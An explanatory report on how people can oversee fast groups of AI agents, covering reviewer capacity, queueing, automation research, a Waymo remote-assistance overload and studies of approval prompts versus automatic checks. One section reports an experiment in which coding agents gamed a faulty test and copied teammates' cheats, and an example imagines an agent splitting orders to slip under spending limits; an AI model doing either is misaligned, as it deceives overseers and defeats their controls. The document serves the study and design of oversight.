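# Human oversight of AI agents that interact faster than people can follow

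## What overseeing a group of fast agents asks of a person

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches an AI system while it works and steps in to limit the harm it might do. This kind of supervision is older than AI. Pilots supervise autopilots, control room operators supervise chemical plants and power stations, and psychologists have studied how well people do such work since the 1940s. Companies now run groups of AI agents that hand work to one another many times a minute, but the people responsible for the results can't read any faster than before.

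An agent here is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. A chatbot that gives one answer and stops has no such loop. In the agents discussed here, a large language model does the planning. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions, such as sending an email or changing a database record, and turns the results back into text for the model. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it.

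### How work passes between agents

A multi-agent pipeline consists of several agents that divide a job and pass tasks, messages and results to one another. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) mentions planners, executors and evaluators as typical roles. Roughly, a planner breaks the job into tasks, executors carry them out, and an evaluator checks the results. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes a task, a result or authority to another. Often the receiving agent gets only a piece of text, which may contain much less than the sender had in front of it, and any missing detail stays missing unless the receiver asks for it. The paper lists failing to supply information that another agent needs, and failing to request it, among the ways in which groups of agents fail.

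This example uses a hypothetical manufacturer and illustrative figures. The manufacturer has thirty purchasing agents, which divide up the work of collecting requests from the factories, comparing suppliers, negotiating, placing orders and paying invoices. Each agent sends 4 messages a minute of about 100 words, so the group produces 120 messages and 12,000 words a minute, or the length of a short novel every four minutes. Together the agents take 12 outside actions a minute, or 720 an hour. An outside action changes something beyond the pipeline, such as sending an order to a supplier or moving money out of the bank. One outside action in 500 is harmful, such as a payment on a forged invoice, so a harmful action occurs every 42 minutes on average. Two people, called overseers, are responsible for noticing when agents go wrong and correcting or stopping them. Each overseer needs 45 seconds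 to review one action carefully.

The pipeline can outrun them in different ways, and it helps to keep these apart because the remedies differ.

Events can happen too fast for a person to intervene. If an agent pays a forged invoice two seconds after receiving it, an overseer who spots the forgery in ten seconds has worked quickly but is still too late to stop the payment, even if it is the only invoice that day.

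There can also be too many events to review, even when speed doesn't matter. Suppose every outside action sat in a queue for an hour before it took effect. In that hour 720 actions would join the queue, and the two overseers, at 45 seconds a review, could get through at most 160. The other 560 would go ahead unreviewed. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats this as a problem of allocating attention: one supervisor cannot review every decision of a fleet of agents that never stops working, so somebody has to decide which agents to scrutinize and when an agent must pause and ask. Some writers express the limit as a number of agents. Davenport (2026), in *It’s the Agents, Stupid!*, holds that a person can stay in the loop with perhaps fewer than ten, and wants large swarms outlawed. That limit is an experienced observer's guess, and the number of agents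 is probably the wrong thing to count, because three agents that each act every second would be harder to follow than thirty that each act once an hour.

Finally, the fault may not lie in any single message. Suppose one purchasing agent learns that a supplier's safety certificate expires on Friday, but passes on a summary that describes the supplier as certified. A second agent ranks the supplier first, and a third orders parts for delivery the following week. An overseer could read and approve all three messages because each looks reasonable by itself. To see the fault, the overseer must connect the first agent's source document with the third agent's delivery date. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction* explains why this is awkward even with a complete record. An agent's action may depend on an earlier observation, a remembered conclusion or another agent's message, so causes branch and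 join rather than form a single chain, and a chronological log mixes the branches together.

Delaying payments gives an overseer time to step in before the money moves, but it doesn't reduce the amount of activity to review. Hiring more overseers divides that work, but it can make faults spread across many interactions harder to find, because each person sees fewer of the interactions.

### Approving actions and watching them

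The two basic arrangements for oversight are a person in the loop, who must approve an action before it happens, and a person on the loop, who watches the agents act and can intervene. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg makes much the same distinction in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. At the manufacturer, overseers in the loop would receive an approval prompt for every order and allow or refuse it before it goes out. Overseers on the loop would watch orders go by on a screen and use a stop control when something looked wrong.

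People often use "human in the loop" loosely for both arrangements. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the phrase has several origins. In aviation the person in the loop prevents harm, in debates about autonomous weapons the person authorises an attack, and in machine learning the person labels data or corrects outputs for the system to learn from. A company that reports having a human in the loop may mean any of these.

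Requiring approval makes the pipeline as slow as its overseers, which can undermine the reason for using agents at all, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis. Watching keeps the speed, but the same analysis suggests that an emergency stop or a rollback may do little good once an agent has taken an irreversible action. Most companies seem to have avoided this choice so far by limiting how much agents do on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains, in which 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before intervention and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Such limits are hard to apply to fast groups of agents. If each message counts as a step, the thirty purchasing agents get through ten steps in five seconds.

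### Knowing what is going on

An overseer has to know what is happening in order to approve or stop anything, and the standard account of what this knowledge involves comes from research on pilots. In 1995 Mica Endsley, an engineer who worked on cockpit design, defined three levels of situation awareness: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for the task, and anticipating what will happen next. An overseer at the manufacturer who sees an order for 400 pumps has reached level one. An overseer who realises that another agent ordered the same 400 pumps an hour ago has reached level two. At level three, the overseer also recognises that both deliveries will arrive on Thursday and that paying for them will leave too little cash for wages. Each level depends on the one below it, and a display that lists every order perfectly may still leave its reader at level one.

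People who do a job themselves build up more of this awareness than people who watch a machine do it. When the machine fails, the watchers respond more slowly and less well than someone who had been doing the work all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It arises because people's skills fade without use, the machine may give them less information than doing the work did, and they shift from acting on information to passively receiving it. Mitchell and colleagues see the same shift in software developers who use coding agents and grow distant from the code they must review. The shift may well be larger for someone who watches thirty agents at once, but that is an extrapolation from their evidence, which comes mostly from individuals working with chatbots and coding assistants.

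### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the difficulty. It covers factories and other process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argues that designers see the human operator as unreliable and try to replace the operator with automation. But designers make errors too, and these become a major source of trouble in running the plant. Since designers cannot automate everything, the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks for which nobody has planned much support. In practice, the operator's two remaining jobs are to monitor the automatic system and to take over when it fails.

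Taking over requires skills that monitoring does not maintain. An experienced operator changes a plant's settings in a few smooth moves, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that after months of watching, the expert may have become a novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people easily retrieve what they use often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. An operator also needs to know the plant's present state. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over at once has to act on minimal information. Takeovers also happen when something unusual is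 wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than normal.

Monitoring may be harder than it looks. Bainbridge, citing experiments on vigilance, argued that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

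Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies its criteria more accurately. Even an alert person therefore cannot check in real time whether the computer is deciding correctly, and can only judge more generally whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the company automated because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgment should prevail when the person and the computer disagree.

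Some of Bainbridge's remedies seem well suited to AI agents. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. If a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the largest investment in training that person.

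In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley found that Bainbridge's warnings still apply and that AI adds new difficulties, including that people struggle to understand AI systems and recognize their limits. One step in Bainbridge's reasoning needs changing. It assumed that an engineer could fully specify the decisions, so that a correct answer existed and the computer was better at finding it. Purchasing agents make looser judgments, such as whether a supplier's excuse for a late delivery is believable. A person's opinion is useful on such questions, and to that extent the monitor's task is less absurd than it was in 1983. But the overseer lacks the target value that plant operators could compare with the actual one on their display.

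Psychologists have names for three lapses that recur in this kind of oversight. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect fewer rare signals the longer one watches. Automation complacency is checking a system less than its actual error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. Automation bias is relying on a system's output, including what it omits, instead of checking for oneself.

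### When oversight counts as meaningful

Laws and company policies call for "meaningful" or "effective" human oversight but seldom define either word. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat the two as synonyms in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

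The overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks this power if the stop button does not work or the workplace routinely ignores objections. The manufacturer's overseers have causal power over a payment only while somebody can still hold it or call it back.

Overseers need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how they might intervene and what would follow if they did. They do not need perfect knowledge, but even a full record does not guarantee that they will know enough. In the user studies behind *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but consequential errors in an agent system's wordy account of its work. The researchers then built a better interface, which helped people find errors faster and feel more confident but hardly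 improved their accuracy in judging correctness.

Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through, which includes keeping one's attention on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Even a conscientious person's oversight then becomes ineffective. They add that when a system is very reliable, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks.

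The overseer must also have fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. A buyer whose bonus depends on the number of completed orders has a reason to let doubtful ones through. Such conflicts are common with AI agents because the person overseeing the agent is often the one who wants the job finished.

Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility also requires power, access and self-control together. On this view, an overseer who could not have known about a forged invoice, or could not have stopped the payment in time, is not morally responsible for the loss, even if their job description makes them responsible. They caution that legal responsibility follows its own rules. A company that has a person monitor an unreadable stream of messages gets very little protection against such losses, even though it has someone to blame.

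*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) extends the four conditions with ideas from the psychology of work, such as giving overseers a role they find meaningful. A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar adopted the conditions as the factors that shape how effective oversight is. Sterz and colleagues derived them by argument, without measuring overseers at work, and deliberately left open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", since that varies with the setting. The conditions are therefore more useful for identifying bad oversight than for confirming that oversight is good.

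Speed makes it harder both to judge and to intervene. With a few seconds to respond, a person may not learn enough to judge, and if the chance to override lasts only a fraction of a second, they may fail to press the button in time. The two overseers at the manufacturer can do little about either problem during a shift, because the company decided beforehand how long a payment can still be held, which orders wait for approval, and what appears on the screen.

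## Calculating how much agent activity people can follow

Before it deploys a group of agents, a company can estimate whether its overseers will keep up. It needs to know how often the agents will need a person's attention, how long each review takes, and how many people are on duty. Arithmetic then gives an upper limit on how much agent activity the overseers can follow. Their real capacity is lower, because requests arrive unevenly and nobody works every second of a shift.

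The manufacturer's overseers cannot read everything the agents write. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies put the average silent reading speed of adults at 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. The thirty purchasing agents together write 12,000 words a minute, so keeping up would take about fifty people reading without a break.

### How often a person must look

An overseer can skip most of the detail if what they are watching changes slowly. In 1964 John Senders, who studied how people read instrument panels, used a theorem from communications engineering to calculate how often someone needs to look at a dial. If the needle's fastest swings repeat W times a second (the signal's bandwidth), someone who reads the dial at even intervals, at least 2W times a second, can reconstruct its whole movement, even between readings. For a needle that swings back and forth at most once every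 ten seconds, they therefore need to look every five seconds.

Each look also takes time. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, give the share of an observer's time that one dial takes up as

T = 2W × (K log₂(A/E) + C)

where A is the typical size of the signal's variations, E is the error the observer can tolerate, K is the time a person needs to take in one bit of information, and C is a fixed time for moving the eyes and settling on the dial. Faster signals and finer readings both cost more. Adding up T for every dial on a panel gives the total workload, and if the total exceeds 1, one person cannot keep up.

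People seem to divide their attention roughly in this way. *Visual sampling processes revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes the classic experiment, in which five people watched six dials and how often they looked at each one rose linearly with its bandwidth. But Senders and colleagues warned that most real monitoring is "check-reading", where the observer only wants to know whether a value is still within its limits. A check-reader can ignore a needle that is far from the limit until the chance that it has crossed becomes too high.

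The model works well for running totals. Suppose the manufacturer's screen shows each agent's rate of spending, and these rates rise and fall no faster than once every ten minutes. A person then has to check each rate every five minutes, which means six checks a minute for thirty agents. At two seconds each, the checks take a fifth of that person's time.

Checking at intervals works for a gauge because the needle has to pass through the positions between readings, so an observer who looks away briefly loses little. It doesn't work for messages or payments, because a forged invoice leaves no mark on the genuine invoices before and after it. Reading every tenth invoice helps an overseer estimate how common forgeries are, but not determine whether a particular unread invoice is genuine.

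### How many agents one person can handle

Robotics researchers approached capacity from the other direction and asked how many robots one person can keep usefully busy. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and on the interaction time, which is how long a person needs to set it going again:

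fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, the fan-out is four. While the operator helps one robot, the other three work alone.

At the manufacturer, each agent takes an outside action every 150 seconds on average. If every such action needs approval, the neglect time is 150 seconds and the interaction time is 45 seconds, the length of a careful review. The fan-out is 4.3 agents per person, so two overseers could serve eight or nine of the thirty agents.

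Even this is optimistic, because the formula leaves out the time a robot spends waiting for help. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell corrected it in 2008 by adding waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

They counted three sources of delay: the operator needs a moment to get oriented, may be busy with another vehicle, and may not have noticed that this one needs attention. In their simulation of drones, including these delays cut the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, and failure to notice was the main cause. If the purchasing agents wait another 45 seconds on average, the fan-out falls from 4.3 to 2.7.

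The two inputs are also harder to measure than they look in the formula. Olsen and Goodrich found in early experiments that interaction effort grows with the number of robots, since the operator must choose which to help next and then work out its situation. They thought this second step, acquiring context, was probably the largest contributor to an upper bound on fan-out, however capable the robots became. Neglect time can also be misleading, because a robot may be closing in on its target at full speed while driving into a dead end, and an agent may work fluently for an hour on a contract with the wrong supplier. To oversee agents, a company should therefore measure how long one can go before the risk of a serious error becomes unacceptable, which may be well before it stops or asks for help.

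This research is also hard to apply to a pipeline because Crandall and Cummings (2007), like much of the work on fan-out, assume that the robots perform independent tasks. Purchasing agents depend on one another, so judging one order may mean reading what several agents wrote. The group sends ten messages for every outside action, and reading those messages, about 1,000 words in total, takes more than four minutes. If a proper review meant reading all of them, the two overseers could check about 28 actions an hour instead of 160. A company should time its own overseers on realistic cases, including some where the fault spans several agents, before it relies on a figure like 45 seconds.

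### Why overseers need spare time

The limit of 160 reviews an hour, or 22% of the agents' outside actions, assumes that the two overseers never pause, which the company shouldn't plan on. Senders and colleagues treated attention as a single channel that handles one demand at a time while others queue, and engineers have well-established mathematics for queues.

Requests that arrive at random sometimes bunch together and sometimes leave gaps. Overseers cannot use the gaps to review requests that have not arrived yet, so a queue forms even when they have enough time on average. When two overseers share one queue, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by u² / (1 − u²), where u is the share of time each overseer is busy. As u approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait rises sharply.

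| Requests an hour | Time overseers are busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 112 | 70% | 43 seconds |
| 128 | 80% | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| 144 | 90% | 3 minutes 12 seconds |
| 152 | 95% | about 7 minutes |

Going from 112 to 152 requests an hour adds about a third to the work and makes the wait nearly ten times as long. These figures assume that requests arrive independently and that some reviews take much longer than others. If every review took exactly 45 seconds, the waits would be roughly half as long but rise in the same way. Above 160 requests an hour, the queue keeps growing.

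People also seem to perform worse when they are nearly always busy. In 2007 Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them to new targets. With 16 missiles, performance and situation awareness both fell significantly. The researchers proposed expecting such a decline when people are busy more than 70% of the time, and noted that air traffic controllers show a similar drop when they handle too many aircraft. This is decent evidence of a ceiling, but the exact figure is less certain for AI agents, because redirecting simulated missiles is quite different from reading invoices for a whole shift. Still, 70% is a sensible planning figure, and the queue arithmetic is a separate reason to stay near it.

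With a 70% ceiling, the manufacturer's two overseers can check 112 of the agents' 720 actions an hour, or 16%. Checking all of them would take thirteen people. The agents take 11 or 12 harmful actions in an eight-hour shift. If the overseers picked actions at random, they would review fewer than two of the harmful ones and might not recognise them as harmful. The company therefore has to send the overseers the riskiest actions first.

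### When requests and faults arrive together

The table assumes that agents make requests independently of one another. If all thirty agents ask for approval at the same moment, two overseers need more than 11 minutes to clear the queue, even though their average workload may be light. This is likely when something changes for every agent at once, such as a bank's payment system going down.

Something similar happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco, on 20 December 2025. A power cut hit nearly a third of the city and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car sometimes also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can go. The company had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

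Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m. the volume of requests rose far above normal and responses slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. In all, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, so they could handle most junctions, but the system of checks still failed. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

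The overload also affected emergency managers, who called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, the Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing. One of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge in requests, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Stalled cars also blocked other Waymo cars. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case.

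About two months later, Waymo (2026) said it had around 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio is hard to judge without knowing how often the cars ask for help, because one person could easily serve 43 cars that each ask once a day, but not 43 cars that all ask within ten minutes. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that seven companies answered a senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often their assistants step in.

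Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Marking an area is probably the more useful change for AI agents, because it lets one human decision replace hundreds of nearly identical ones. If thirty purchasing agents all ask whether to trust a bank's new confirmation format, an overseer should be able to answer once for the whole group. The manufacturer also has to decide what an agent does when nobody answers. Waymo's cars waited, so the overload caused delays, but purchasing agents that go ahead after a timeout would make payments nobody had reviewed.

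Faults can cluster, just as requests can, because agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs and one agent's error can pass to the next and grow (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*).

Agents can also copy one another's misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems that included a faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the faulty test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating. When the team's shared record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated. When it showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated.

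Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Across these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% were cheating after three rounds.

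These results show that faults can spread quickly, but not how often this happens in real work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating didn't always last, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

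For the manufacturer, an average of one harmful action in 500 could therefore mean long quiet periods broken by sudden bursts. Suppose one purchasing agent splits an order in two to stay under a spending limit, the others see that it worked, and thirty such orders go out within an hour. A random check of 16% of actions would almost certainly include at least one of them, but would have only a 16% chance of including a single isolated fault. So bursts are easier to discover, but they are harder to contain, because many of the orders have already gone out and the overseers must find the rest while their normal queue grows. Vaid's evidence suggests that rejecting the one order they found may not stop other agents from copying it, so an overseer should probably also remove it from the shared record and warn the other agents.

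### One person and a hundred robots

Trials with robot swarms seem to suggest the opposite. OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tested swarms of small drones and ground vehicles in mock urban operations. Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker studied one team's swarm commanders to find out whether a single person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds. They estimated each commander's workload from body sensors. The estimates sometimes crossed the threshold for overload, but the commanders were able to complete their missions.

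They managed this because they did not control or check each robot. A commander picked a ready-made tactic, such as surveilling a building, and software assigned vehicles and planned their routes. In fan-out terms, the commander was interacting with a handful of groups.

That approach carries over to directing AI agents. One person could probably give thirty purchasing agents a common goal, such as finding a second supplier for every critical part, and follow their progress on a screen. The approach is much less suited to catching individual errors. A swarm can lose a few drones and still finish its mission, so the commander can ignore most single failures. A drone that has crashed or stopped is also fairly easy to identify. But a payment on a forged invoice looks like any other payment, and a single one may cost more than the agents save in a month. The OFFSET trials therefore provide little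 evidence about whether someone can supervise a hundred agents whose individual actions each need checking.

### Setting a limit in advance

The Australian framework by Reid and colleagues defines "oversight saturation" as the point at which agents act too fast and on too large a scale for their overseers to keep up. Reviewers begin to trust what they see and approve it by reflex, and some stop engaging at all. Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can begin long before any particular failure gets through, so a record without failures is weak evidence that the overseers are keeping up.

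As a remedy, the framework proposes reviewer capacity thresholds, which are limits the company sets on the load each reviewer can sustain, by risk level and time period. If the load exceeds a limit, the system must slow the work, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The framework gives no numbers, so each company has to set its own. For the manufacturer, a reasonable starting point would be 56 routine reviews an hour per overseer (70% of 80), and far fewer for contracts that take ten minutes to read.

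The company should check the load over periods of a few minutes, because an hourly average can hide a surge. At Waymo, less than an hour passed between the rise in requests and the suspension of the service. Few companies could call in and brief extra reviewers in that time, so the agents should be slowed or paused automatically.

The framework also lists what to track: the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each review, how often reviewers escalate or override, and how many planted errors they catch. Relying on the first two alone would be a mistake, because overseers under pressure can clear a queue by spending 15 seconds on each action instead of 45, which raises the pair's output from 160 to 480 an hour. The queue then looks healthy, and the superficial checking shows up only in the shorter reviews and the missed errors.

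## Deciding which actions wait for a person

The manufacturer's two overseers can check 112 of the 720 outside actions that its agents take each hour. The company has to decide beforehand what happens to the rest, and it can choose differently for each kind of action. The strictest option is to hold an action until a person approves it. A lighter option is to have a person approve a plan, which the agents then carry out without asking again. Under a fixed rule, software allows or refuses an action by criteria that people wrote in advance. The company can also let an action go ahead and have a person check a random sample afterwards, or it can leave that kind of action unreviewed.

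### Sorting actions by risk

Whether an action should wait for a person depends mostly on whether anyone could undo it. A person can check an order afterwards if the supplier will cancel it free of charge until the evening. Checking afterwards does little for a payment to a fraudster, who will probably have moved the money by then. An action should count as reversible only if someone would notice the mistake in time and could reverse it at a tolerable cost.

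A company should also consider the size of the possible harm, judging it by the worst plausible case and by running totals. Agents can get around a limit on each order by splitting a large order into small ones, so the manufacturer also needs a daily limit on what all thirty agents together spend with any one supplier.

Overseers have reason to be cautious about new kinds of action, even ones that look harmless. A thousand successful routine reorders are good evidence about the next reorder, but poor evidence about the first purchase from a supplier in a new country. Overseers can require approval for every action of a new kind at first, then review only a sample once they have seen enough of them.

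Waiting for a person can be dangerous. A textbook passage by Raja Parasuraman and Evan Byrne, excerpted by Taylor & Francis, describes Inagaki's 1999 analysis of emergencies such as an engine failure just before take-off. In Inagaki's model, the automation takes control when a person cannot respond effectively in the time available. At the manufacturer, an agent that suspects fraud should freeze the payment at once, since an overseer can release it later. The choice is harder when waiting and acting could both do lasting damage, as when a production line has stopped and only an unknown supplier has the missing part. The company could set a rule in advance that allows such purchases up to a fixed amount.

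Applied to the purchasing agents, the criteria might give these arrangements:

| Kind of action | Arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a known supplier for a price | No review | Commits the company to nothing |
| Reordering a stock part from a known supplier | Sampling afterwards | Small, familiar and easy to cancel |
| Finding a second supplier for a critical part | Approval of the plan | Many small steps serve one large decision |
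| Paying a bank account for the first time | Approval beforehand | Hard to reverse and typical of invoice fraud |
| Raising an agent's own spending limit | Fixed rule: refuse | Would weaken the oversight itself |
| Freezing a suspicious payment | Fixed rule: allow at once | Delay is worse than a mistaken freeze |

Anthropic sorts actions in a similar way in auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code that replaces most approval prompts with automatic checks. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read information go ahead, as do edits to files inside the project, which a developer can undo with version control. A separate AI model judges riskier actions, such as shell commands, and can block them. Its default rules cover irreversible destruction, sending data outside, switching off logs, changing the agent's own permissions and interfering with other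 people's jobs. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

Fixed rules act instantly and need no human attention, but they can only check for things that ordinary software can recognise. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code with the tool's built-in permission rules. The rules could express 16.6% of the instructions by an automated estimate, and human labelling suggested that the true share was well below that. A rule can block a command or a file, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what the file contains. Similarly, the manufacturer can write a rule against paying new bank accounts, but not one against buying parts that nobody needs.

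### How much of the decision to hand over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a way to decide which parts of a job to automate and how far. Their model has four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the choosing stage, for example, a machine at a low level offers the person several options, at a higher level it acts unless the person vetoes its choice, and at the highest it decides alone. Software that handles invoices might fetch each one and compare it with the order and the delivery note, but let a buyer decide whether to pay.

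In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, counting later stages and higher levels as more automation. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 if a result always falls as automation increases to +1 if it always rises. Routine performance tended to improve with more automation (average correlation 0.51). When the automation failed completely and people had to do the task by hand, they tended to perform worse if they had been working with more automation (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29), although the results varied and two experiments found the opposite.

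The trade-off looked steepest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that spanned this change, the correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure is less reliable because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured it. Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation that brought the benefits without the drawbacks. They advised keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions where a poor takeover would have serious consequences.

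Another experiment, *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), supports the same conclusion. When a computer located and identified targets but the pilot kept the final decision to release a weapon, pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation.

It is less clear how far such results apply outside the laboratory. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict performance in complex systems, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. Wickens (2017) defends the model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* and argues that adjusting it can answer some of the criticism. The experiments also tested how people take over from a machine that has stopped working, whereas an overseer of AI agents more often has to spot one bad decision among many good ones.

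A person who is asked to approve an agent's choice can still reject it, but gets little practice at choosing. For a few important decisions, a manufacturer could instead show one of its buyers the evidence on three suppliers and ask for a choice before revealing which one the agent prefers. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so it suits decisions that come up only a few times a day.

### Approving one action after another

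*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of approval prompts for AI agents. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

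Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Repetition made testers worse at blocking dangerous commands, as research on attention would predict. But it can't be the main explanation for their low rate, because they approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on.

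In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester approved, and in six the tester blocked one that auto mode allowed. That means both caught the command in 137 cases and both missed it in 110. If the same testers had reviewed only what auto mode let through, and had been no more attentive, they would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 with auto mode alone to 943.

Anthropic also reported that, in ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Many users have found ways to see fewer prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed altogether. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. At the manufacturer, where one action in 500 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of actions. The approval rate is worrying only alongside evidence,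 such as the experiment's, that people also approve dangerous commands.

Another comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each session and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

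### What the approval study leaves open

The testers were working on projects that weren't their own, and they had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. A developer protecting a real customer database might read more carefully. But people often take more care than usual when they know they're being evaluated, so the testers could have been either more or less careful than developers normally are. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the experiment. In its earlier tests on 10,000 of its employees' actions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.

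Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it has a commercial reason to reduce interruptions: it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on the announcement, accepted that constant approval requests don't make people safe. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

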